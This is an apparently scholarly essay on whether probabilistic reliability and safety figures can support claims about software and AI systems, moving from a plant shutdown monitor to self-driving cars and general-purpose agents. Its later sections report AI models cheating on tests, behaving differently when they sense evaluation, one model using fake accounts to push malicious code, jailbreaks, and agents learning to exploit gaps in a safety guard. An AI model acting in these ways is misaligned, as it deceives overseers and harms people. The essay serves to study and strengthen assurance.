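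An assessor who can't estimate the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed can work backwards from an acceptable risk. Ord and colleagues do this for their main test case, the Large Hadron Collider, using a limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. The risk of disaster would then have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider that too low to accept without a further argument. Many physicists would probably say they have one, because a gap in a safety proof does not make a far-fetched disaster plausible.

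The method is most convincing against extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the same collider. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, that figure holds only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻³⁶. Nobody has evidence for a number that small, though the real risk may well be negligible.

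Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise a near-zero estimate than to lower it, because nearly every alternative is higher. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should stand, the weighted average of that figure and their own is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original figure.

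The shutdown monitor's assessor could make a mistake too, such as multiplying two figures that are not independent. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of a serious mistake, and that in this case the monitor gives no protection, so that only the controller's 10⁻³ remains. The extra risk is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

This adds about 9% to the plant's total of 1.14 × 10⁻⁵, which the assessor could reasonably ignore, but it is ten times the plant's target of 10⁻⁷. A total built from this argument could meet the target only if the chance of a serious mistake were below one in 10,000. Even published analyses contain small mistakes, and a physicist later found some in how different versions of the Brookhaven analysis stated its probabilities.

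Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculation independently, and having a "red team" argue for the danger while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. Both would cost the plant's owner far less than another proof.

### What the standards do

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, divides safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each with a numerical limit. Ladkin and Littlewood calculate how much failure-free experience would support each limit with 99% confidence:

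| Level | Limit on pfd | Failure-free demands needed | Limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 460 million |

The monitor's 30,000 simulated demands are enough for 95% confidence but fewer than the 46,000 required for SIL 4. For equipment that works continuously, a single copy would have to run for about 52,000 years to meet SIL 4.

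The standard does not require anyone to collect this experience for software. A program is assigned the same level as the safety function it helps to perform, and its developers then follow a list of recommended methods. Ladkin and Littlewood find this odd, because the function can't meet its limit unless the software does. They know of very few cases in which a developer has adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to assessors, and they think such demonstrations should be routine.

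Aviation authorities avoid giving software a failure probability. The FAA uses its numerical limits only for what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards, such as worn-out components, and relies on development assurance to catch mistakes in requirements and design. It also considers the probability of errors by pilots or maintenance staff infeasible to calculate. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, mentions software reliability models only under "Alternative Methods", according to the contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* says this is because there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

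The FAA does not treat its limits as exact, even for hardware. Data on component failures are imprecise, so the agency may accept a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. If a factor of three is reasonable for components that engineers have counted by the thousand, a judgment about a single specification should get a much larger allowance.

IEC 61508 therefore assigns software a number without requiring evidence that the software meets it. The aviation approach, which requires evidence but assigns no number, is more candid, but it doesn't show a regulator how much the evidence is worth. Littlewood and Rushby think the good record of airborne software supports very low probabilities of imperfection. That record is impressive, but it comes from many flights by a limited number of programs, so it is stronger evidence about those programs than about a new one.

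### Which uses survive

The numbers are most useful for ranking doubts, provided that the gaps between them are large. After the monitor's tests, C contributes 10⁻⁵ to the plant's total, sensor errors contribute 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, and faults that the tests could have revealed contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, C would still contribute more than those faults, so the engineers can stop running tests of the same kind. But the sensor errors could contribute more than C, so the engineers can't tell from these figures whether to review the requirements or the sensors first. When analysts can't validate their data, the FAA recommends this sort of check to show that the uncertainty would not change the conclusion.

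Comparing designs also works well, because the same doubtful figure often appears in both estimates. If the controller and the monitor share their sensors, sensor errors add 1.2 × 10⁻³ to the plant's chance of failure. If they have separate sensors that fail independently, the errors add 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻³ could be ten times too high or too low, and separate sensors would still make the contribution from sensor errors a thousand times smaller, because the ratio depends only on the controller's pfd, which tests can support.

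A floor, such as a claim limit, needs even less precision. The assessor doesn't have to know the chance of a hidden mistake, only that it is unlikely to be below some value. Ord and colleagues give a good reason to have a floor, but they don't show why it should be 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. A drawback is that when the target is 10⁻⁷, a floor of 10⁻⁵ rules out excellent designs as well as mediocre ones.

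Licensing by threshold is defensible when tests can check whether a system meets the threshold, as they can for a pfd of 10⁻³. Below that range, a regulator can still use the numbers to refuse a licence, but they are much weaker grounds for granting one. The plant's total is 114 times its target, and would be 14 times the target even without C, so the assessor's judgments would have to be badly wrong for the plant to meet it. If a different assessor arrived at 8 × 10⁻⁸, a small error in one judgment could mean that the correct total was above the 10⁻⁷ limit, and operating records would not reveal the error for centuries. A company could also adjust its judgments until the total fell just below the limit, and the regulator would have no data to prove it wrong.

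## Testing the reliability assumptions on adaptive and general-purpose AI

Every figure that the assessor drew from the shutdown monitor's 30,000 clean tests starts from one expression. A system that fails on a fraction θ of demands passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − θ)ⁿ.

This is right only under five assumptions:

1. The system stays the same throughout, so θ does not change.
2. The tests contain the same mix of demands as real use.
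3. One result has no influence on the next, so the probabilities multiply.
4. Somebody can tell when the system has failed.
5. The system behaves the same in tests as in service, and nobody in service is searching for demands that defeat it.

All five assumptions are reasonable for a few lines of code that read three thermometers. But suppose the engineers replace the monitor's fixed rule with a small neural network, which they train on old temperature records and then freeze. Or suppose the operators hand part of their work to a general-purpose agent, a language model that writes reports, changes settings and runs other software. A self-driving car falls between the two, because it relies on learned software in a messy environment but has only one job.

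### Updates, fine-tuning and memory

If engineers change a system after testing it, the test results describe the old version. For vehicles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, and it requires some road testing for every new version. Under this rule, a company that updates its model every month would never have more than a month of evidence for its current version.

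Developers usually believe that the new version is better and want credit for that. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, proved that using the old version's distribution of possible pfds as the prior for the new one is optimistic. This holds even for an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse, and who might therefore call the prior cautious.

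An invented example shows why. The old version's pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹, and the new version passes 1,000 tests. If we use the old distribution as the prior for the new version, the tests practically rule out 10⁻¹, and the expected pfd is about 10⁻⁴. But the new version would also be "no worse" if a good old version stayed the same and a bad one improved from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³. The improved bad version is still ten times as likely to fail on demand as the good one, but it passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time. The tests therefore no longer rule out the bad case, and the expected pfd is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴.

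The gap grows with testing. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old version has an average pfd of about 10⁻³:

| Failure-free tests of the new version | Expected pfd, old distribution as prior | Worst case if the new version is certainly no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

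They repair this by stating a confidence that the new version is no worse and searching for the worst prior that fits. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old pfd was below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that the new one is no higher. The worst-case expected pfd is 0.11 before any tests and 0.00104 after 1,000 clean ones. It never falls below 0.001, however long the tests go on. To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about the old version, for example by giving some probability that it was perfect or by stating a full distribution for its pfd, as in the table. Nobody has grounds for believing that a large neural network is perfect, and assessors can rarely supply a full distribution.

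Companies could also extrapolate from the trend in past failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of data from Waymo, a self-driving car company, covering 528 occasions on which a human driver had to take over. The better models put the median distance to the next takeover at 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but they can't certify the latest version, because a bad update could sharply raise the failure rate and the model would not reflect the change until the next failure.

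For language models, it is hard to establish even that a new version is "no worse" than an older one. During a July 2026 test of its hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the newer models could still be worse in use, even though they did no worse in tests.

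Fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) also produces a new system. Memory is a subtler problem because an agent that keeps notes between tasks may respond differently to the same request next week, even though nobody has changed the model. The assessor can treat the system as fixed by counting the notes as part of the input, but then tests that start with empty notes no longer resemble real use. Clearing the memory after every task avoids both problems but makes the agent less useful.

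### A changing mix of demands

A pfd is an average over the demands that a system meets:

pfd = sum over kinds of demand of (share of demands) × (chance of failure on that kind).

Suppose the monitor's neural network fails on one in ten coolant leaks, and leaks make up one in 10,000 test demands. Leaks then contribute 10⁻⁵ to the pfd. If the pipes corrode until one demand in 100 is a leak, that contribution rises to 10⁻³, although the network has not changed.

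If no kind of demand becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests, the pfd can't grow by more than a factor of k. An assessor who can defend a value for k can therefore keep the old evidence and weaken the claim by that factor. No finite k can account for a kind of demand that the tests never included.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose another fix, using the example of a self-driving car that has driven through a winter and now faces summer. Their assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the chance of failure per traffic scenario is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the worst-case confidence that the summer failure chance is below 10⁻³ is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about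 as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, but further winter scenarios add less and less.

The 90% is the weak point. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base it on the share of difficult scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. Those shares support the 90% only if the car fails mostly in difficult scenarios. A car that has trouble with cyclists might do worse in summer, even on dry roads.

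Littlewood and colleagues point out that a new environment for an old system is mathematically the same problem as a new system in an old environment. Their warning therefore also applies here, and using the distribution from the old environment as the prior for a gentler one is optimistic. The belief that the new environment is gentler can also be wrong. Ariane 5's guidance platform came from Ariane 4, and the engineers wrongly thought the new rocket would be no more demanding.

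A general-purpose agent does not face a fixed range of demands. Its developers can sample last month's requests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real use and simulated deployment alongside fixed tests. These methods reduce the mismatch between tests and real use for familiar requests. But people give a more capable agent more ambitious jobs, so improving the system also changes the demands on it.

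### Failures that come in clusters

Multiplying the chance of success n times assumes that failures are scattered at random. Real failures often come in bursts, because whatever made one demand difficult is still there for the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with two numbers: x, the pfd, and λ, the chance that one failure is followed by another. If demands are independent, λ equals x. In general,

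P(n clean tests) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ is 0.9, failures arrive in bursts of ten on average, and bursts begin only a tenth as often as single failures would. The monitor's 30,000 clean tests would then provide about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones. When λ is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x for any n, so a system with a pfd of 0.1 would have a 90% chance of passing a billion tests.

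Assessors rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao let them state how strongly they suspect that failures cluster, then find the worst prior consistent with that suspicion. In their examples, where the assessor gives clustering a 5% chance, confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴ first rises with clean tests, then levels off, and finally falls towards zero. It falls because a system with independent failures, even one with a small pfd, becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of tests grows. A system with λ equal to 1 and a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ is as likely to produce a long clean run as a short one.

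Even a very small suspicion of clustering can greatly weaken a reliability claim. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, an imperfect system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who gives clustering a 0.35% chance can be 99% confident only that the pfd is below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times worse.

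Taken literally, λ = 1 is far-fetched, since it describes a system that never fails again after one success and never recovers after one failure. But a broken test oracle produces exactly this record, and so does a test generator that leaves out every hard case. The assessor can reduce the suspicion by planting known failures to check the oracle and by resetting the system between tests. A belief in perfection helps too. With probability p of perfection, suspicion φ of clustering and a claimed bound b, confidence in the bound rises with clean tests towards

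p ÷ [p + (1 − b)φ].

An assessor who is 70% confident of perfection and gives clustering a 1% chance can reach 98.6% confidence. An early failure can also help in the long run, because a system that fails and then recovers cannot have λ equal to 1, but the test campaign must then be much longer.

Independence is a poor assumption for a general-purpose agent. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a request that misleads one copy will often mislead the others, and each step of a long task builds on earlier steps. Repeated runs also look like more evidence than they are. Suppose developers run an agent 50 times on each of 100 tasks, and the results for one task have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction for clustered samples gives

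5,000 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196

independent runs. Similarly, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. This is consistent with a rate of about 11% to 35% on that challenge, and gives hardly any information about the rate on other tasks.

### Judging whether the answer was right

Suppose the judge of the test results, human or automated, notices a failure with probability s. The probability of n clean verdicts is then (1 − sθ)ⁿ, and the upper bound on the failure rate θ grows by a factor of 1/s. A judge that catches 80% of failures only weakens a bound of 10⁻³ to 1.25 × 10⁻³. The problem is much more serious if the judge always misses one kind of failure, because no number of tests can then limit how common that kind is. Training a model until the judge stops reporting failures makes this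 more likely, because the failures that remain are mostly ones the judge can't detect. A value of s measured before the training is therefore too high.

UK AISI built an automated monitor to detect models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times and checked it against known examples of cheating, but still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. People can also miss cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some solutions by Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong, until a closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code.

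Failures can be hard to recognise in a narrow system too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a safety monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened, and the simulation may be wrong. A missed danger is also worse than needless braking, so logs that record only "failure", without its type, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

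Many of an agent's tasks have no reliable judge. Bad advice about a research plan may go unnoticed for years, and experts often disagree even about something as precise as a Lean translation. An assessor can restrict the claim to tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a fixed set of tests. Otherwise, the assessor can only claim to have measured how often the judge objects.

### Models that notice the test

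A model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. Suppose the assessor gives this a 1% chance, and thinks that a model without this habit has a 50% chance of passing every test. After the model passes, the chance that it behaves well only in tests is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%.

The clean record has doubled the suspicion, just as clean test results can increase suspicion that a test oracle is broken. More tests of the same kind can't reduce it.

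Models now often recognize when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites UK AISI results showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading what a model writes is a poor way to detect this awareness. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

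A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to the assessor only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic checks for this by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. The objection is fair, because an assessor who wants to correct a failure rate needs to know the size and direction of the effect.

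peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, a correction for the line's effect that works for one version of a model can be badly wrong for the next.

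Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar decisions in real use. The evaluations covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Its success rate shifted substantially in one direction when it was told the right objective and in the other when it was told a wrong one. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and real use were those that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective.

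An assessor therefore can't assume that test results always make a system look better than it is. A single number also can't capture a model's awareness of being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that most of the measures were unrelated. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would have been unreliable.

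The opposite mistake is also possible, and more dangerous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real problem even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

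The most direct fix is to measure how much failure rates differ between tests and use, which OpenAI has begun to track. If a failure is five times as common in use as in tests, the assessor can multiply the bound by five. But this ratio can only be estimated from failures that happen fairly often. Nobody has shown that a ratio for everyday cheating also applies to the rare, serious failures an assessor cares most about.

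### People who search for failures

The probability of failure on demand (pfd) averages over all demands, so it can be very low even when an attacker can reliably cause a failure by choosing the demand. If one request in a billion would make a model give dangerous help, ordinary users will hardly ever send it. But someone who finds that request can send it every time and publish it for others to use.

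The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. Attacks now take more effort, but the increase in time can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand.

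An assessor can instead estimate how long a search takes. If skilled attackers need five hours on average and success is equally likely at any moment, the chance that one of them succeeds in an eight-hour day is

1 − e^(−8/5) ≈ 80%.

The claim then depends on how many people are trying and how quickly the company notices them, and neither figure comes from ordinary tests.

### Road tests of self-driving cars

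American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In one study, the research organisation RAND calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as those drivers.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2019 with conservative Bayesian inference. Their developers aim for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor has confidence c, before any road tests, that they succeeded. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and any other car is only just worse than a human driver. For 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the number of clean miles is then about

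ln[19 × (1 − c) ÷ c] ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰).

| Confidence before road testing (c) | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road tests, so the argument is only as good as the evidence for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues would get that evidence mainly from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, and that engineers can verify in the usual way. The plant's controller and monitor have the same arrangement.

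When deaths have occurred, the conservative method requires far more miles than the classical one. To show that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 fatal events, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method needs 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

Large fleets have made the smaller mileage figures attainable. At two million miles a week, a fleet would cover 69 million miles in about eight months and 275 million in just over two and a half years. Testing the rates of less severe events takes less driving. For example, 30 million miles without a crash would give 95% confidence that the crash rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per mile.

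A fleet's total mileage usually combines several software versions, cities and seasons, so an assessor must decide which miles count before using these formulas. Much of the newer research addresses this problem. The 2026 work on changing seasons assumes that the software stays fixed and leaves updates for later. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for a firmer statistical basis for tests built from selected traffic situations. Failures may also cluster, because a storm or a faulty map can affect hundreds of cars at once. Since nobody can assume that a car's learned software is perfect, a suspicion of clustering eventually undermines even a failure-free fleet record.

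### What holds for which system

| Assumption | Frozen neural network in the monitor | Self-driving car | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays fixed | Yes, until engineers retrain it | Only between updates | Rarely, because of updates, fine-tuning and memory |
| Tests match real use | Yes, if the plant does not change | Partly, for the places and seasons in the tests | No, except for a narrow kind of task |
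| Demands are independent | Roughly, if demands are rare and the system resets | Doubtful | No |
| Failures are recognisable | Yes, because the plant overheats | Yes for crashes, less so for bad decisions that end safely | Only for tasks with checkable results |
| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Yes | Probably | No |
| Nobody searches for failures | Yes, if outsiders can't reach the sensors | Mostly | No |

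Even with the frozen network, which meets nearly all the assumptions, the engineers no longer have a proof, so they lose the 99.8% confidence in perfection. The 30,000 failure-free tests still support a pfd below 10⁻⁴ with about 95% confidence. The assessor can't multiply that bound by the controller's 10⁻³, because two imperfect programs may fail on the same demands.

Part of the argument still holds for a self-driving car if its safety subsystem is simple enough to verify. For a general-purpose agent, the assessor has to narrow the claim until its assumptions are believable. The operators could freeze one version, clear its memory after each task, and use it only to convert sensor logs into a standard format, which another program can check. If the agent converts 4,600 randomly chosen real logs without a mistake, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000.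 The claim holds only until the next update and does not cover anything else the operators ask the agent to do.

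## Deciding whether the numbers can support an AI safety claim

A safety claim about an AI agent that only converts a plant's sensor logs is narrow enough to test. If the operators also let the agent open valves and change settings, a mistake can overheat the plant, and testing can't cover everything the agent might do. Several research groups want developers to state the remaining risk as a number, as the makers of reactors and aircraft do. Their proposals assign probabilities to quite different things, and each leaves out some ways an AI could cause harm.

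### What the proposed guarantees cover

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, much as the environment model does in the monitor's proof. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, showing how well the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. For the plant, the guarantee might be that, according to a model of the pipes and coolant, no setting the agent chooses has more than a one-in-a-million chance of raising the temperature above 350 degrees.

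They cite civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets its specification over n steps of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that it also does so in the real world at no less than

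(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million per step and the agent takes one step a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.9% after 17 minutes but only 35% after twelve days. Both figures depend on a justified value of ε, and a model that leaves out corrosion, for example, may be wrong from the first step.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. This shows only that an accurate model could exist, and they concede that it may be impossible to model human behaviour in a way that is both accurate and intelligible.

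*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative guarantees as a research goal. It says that methods available in mid-2025 could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes a bound on the risk from AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot. The bound adds the expected risk, calculated from the estimated frequencies of different scenarios, to an allowance for errors in those frequencies. The allowance can easily be the larger term. If the total frequency of scenarios in which the robot always fails is 10⁻⁴ higher than estimated, the allowance must be at least 10⁻⁴, however small the expected risk is.

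*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating a new bound on the probability of harm each time the AI is about to act. The method considers many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it fits the data. The paper compares the theories to members of a committee, one of whom is right but could be outvoted. The method therefore uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real probability of harm cannot be higher than this bound.

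A parameter α sets how improbable a theory can be and still count as plausible. For the bound to hold at all times with probability 1 − δ, α has to be below δ multiplied by the true theory's prior probability. Bengio and colleagues tried this in a game where an agent chose among ten options and too large a payout caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first, so a 99% guarantee needs an α below

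0.01 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The method rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when it was close to one. A model of a real plant would have far more theories, so the true one would start with a much smaller probability, and an equally strong guarantee would require even more caution.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the probability on the training process instead. They describe an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Their theorem has the form

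P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ K × R.

R is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. K is the largest factor by which training could multiply this fraction. The argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that K is small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

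An assessor would still need values for R and K. To use invented values, if R were 10⁻¹² and K were 1,000, the bound would be 10⁻⁹. If training instead multiplied the fraction by a billion (K = 10⁹), the bound would be 10⁻³. The theorem is equally valid in both cases, so evidence about K has to come from elsewhere. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse by people, adversarial questions, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, so an operator who read the bound as the chance of harm from the whole system would be badly misled.

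### What developers state

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models generally make yes-or-no claims, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". These safety cases usually don't give a probability, so a reader has to guess what level of risk counts as unacceptable and how sure the developer is.

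Google DeepMind argues in a safety case that its models are incapable of *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the company listed important objections to its argument but still expected it to hold in the near future. The company neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers recommend that developers state their confidence in the main claim, or at least say which parts of the case they consider weakest. They did not assess confidence themselves because they thought a case with unanswered objections was not ready for that assessment.

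Barrett and colleagues show why a developer might hesitate to give a number. They took a small piece of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, whether they multiplied the confidences or added the doubts. By the same arithmetic, a case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% in each. They doubt that anyone could justify figures this high for judgments about the future. (A case with several independent arguments for the same claim could manage with less.)

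Language models, rather than a panel of experts, estimated the figures for the components. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel of similar models could make the same mistake every time.

A developer can also weaken the claim, for example from "the model poses no cyber risk" to "the chance of damage above a stated sum is at most 1%." Barrett and colleagues expect that a developer could have more confidence in the weaker claim. It would also be more useful to a regulator, who could weigh the 1% risk against the model's benefits.

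### A small guard around a large AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply to AI the established principles for assuring dangerous computer systems. In a 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that engineers should treat an opaque model as an untrusted black box and have something else check its outputs, rather than keep trying to prove that the model is trustworthy. If the checker is simple enough to verify, the assessor can apply the methods used for the shutdown monitor.

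Suppose the agent controls the plant's heaters and valves, and each of its commands goes through a small verified *guard*. The guard calculates what a command would do to the temperature and pressure, and blocks it if either would leave the safe range. For one of these harms to occur, the agent has to issue a harmful command and the guard has to let it through. This resembles the controller and its monitor, so the assessor can try Littlewood and Rushby's bound:

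P(harm from one command) ≤ C + PA × PB.

| Term | Meaning for the guarded agent | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| PA | Chance that the agent issues a command that the guard ought to block | 10⁻³ |
| PB | Chance that the guard has a gap, so that it would let at least one such command through | 10⁻² |
| C | Allowance for harms that the specification fails to name | 10⁻⁵ |

With these values, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per command. At 10,000 commands a day, that allows an average of one harmful command every five days, so a bound that looks small for one command may be far too high for an agent that issues many.

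The bound also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the guard and that blocking a command is always safe. A guard that only blocks commands cannot make the agent act when the plant overheats, so the plant still needs its shutdown monitor.

C is the hardest term to defend. Suppose the agent could release contaminated coolant into a river without much effect on temperature or pressure. If nobody listed this harm, the guard would permit it, and the developers would probably not have trained the agent to avoid it either. Littlewood and Rushby's method assumes that a shared mistake of this kind causes harm on every demand. A 1% chance that the list is incomplete would then make C 10⁻², a thousand times the value in the table. If the agent would cause the missing harm with only one command in 10,000, that figure is much too pessimistic, and the contribution would be 10⁻⁶. But to use the lower figure,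 the assessor has to estimate how often the agent would cause a harm that nobody has thought of.

### When the agent can learn of a gap

The multiplication depends on the theorem's assumption that knowing the monitor is imperfect does not help predict whether the controller will fail. This is reasonable for a controller that engineers wrote without reference to the monitor's mistakes, but it can be false for an agent that adapts to its monitor.

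Training can cause this without anyone intending it. If the developers reward the agent for finishing tasks quickly, and some harmful shortcut gets through a gap, training will reinforce the shortcut. If the guard has no gap, it blocks the shortcut, and the agent earns nothing by trying it. An agent that remembers which commands the guard has blocked can adapt in a similar way while in use. In either case, the agent issues harmful commands more often when the guard has a gap, and the correct bound is

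P(harm from one command) ≤ C + P(harmful command if the guard has a gap) × PB.

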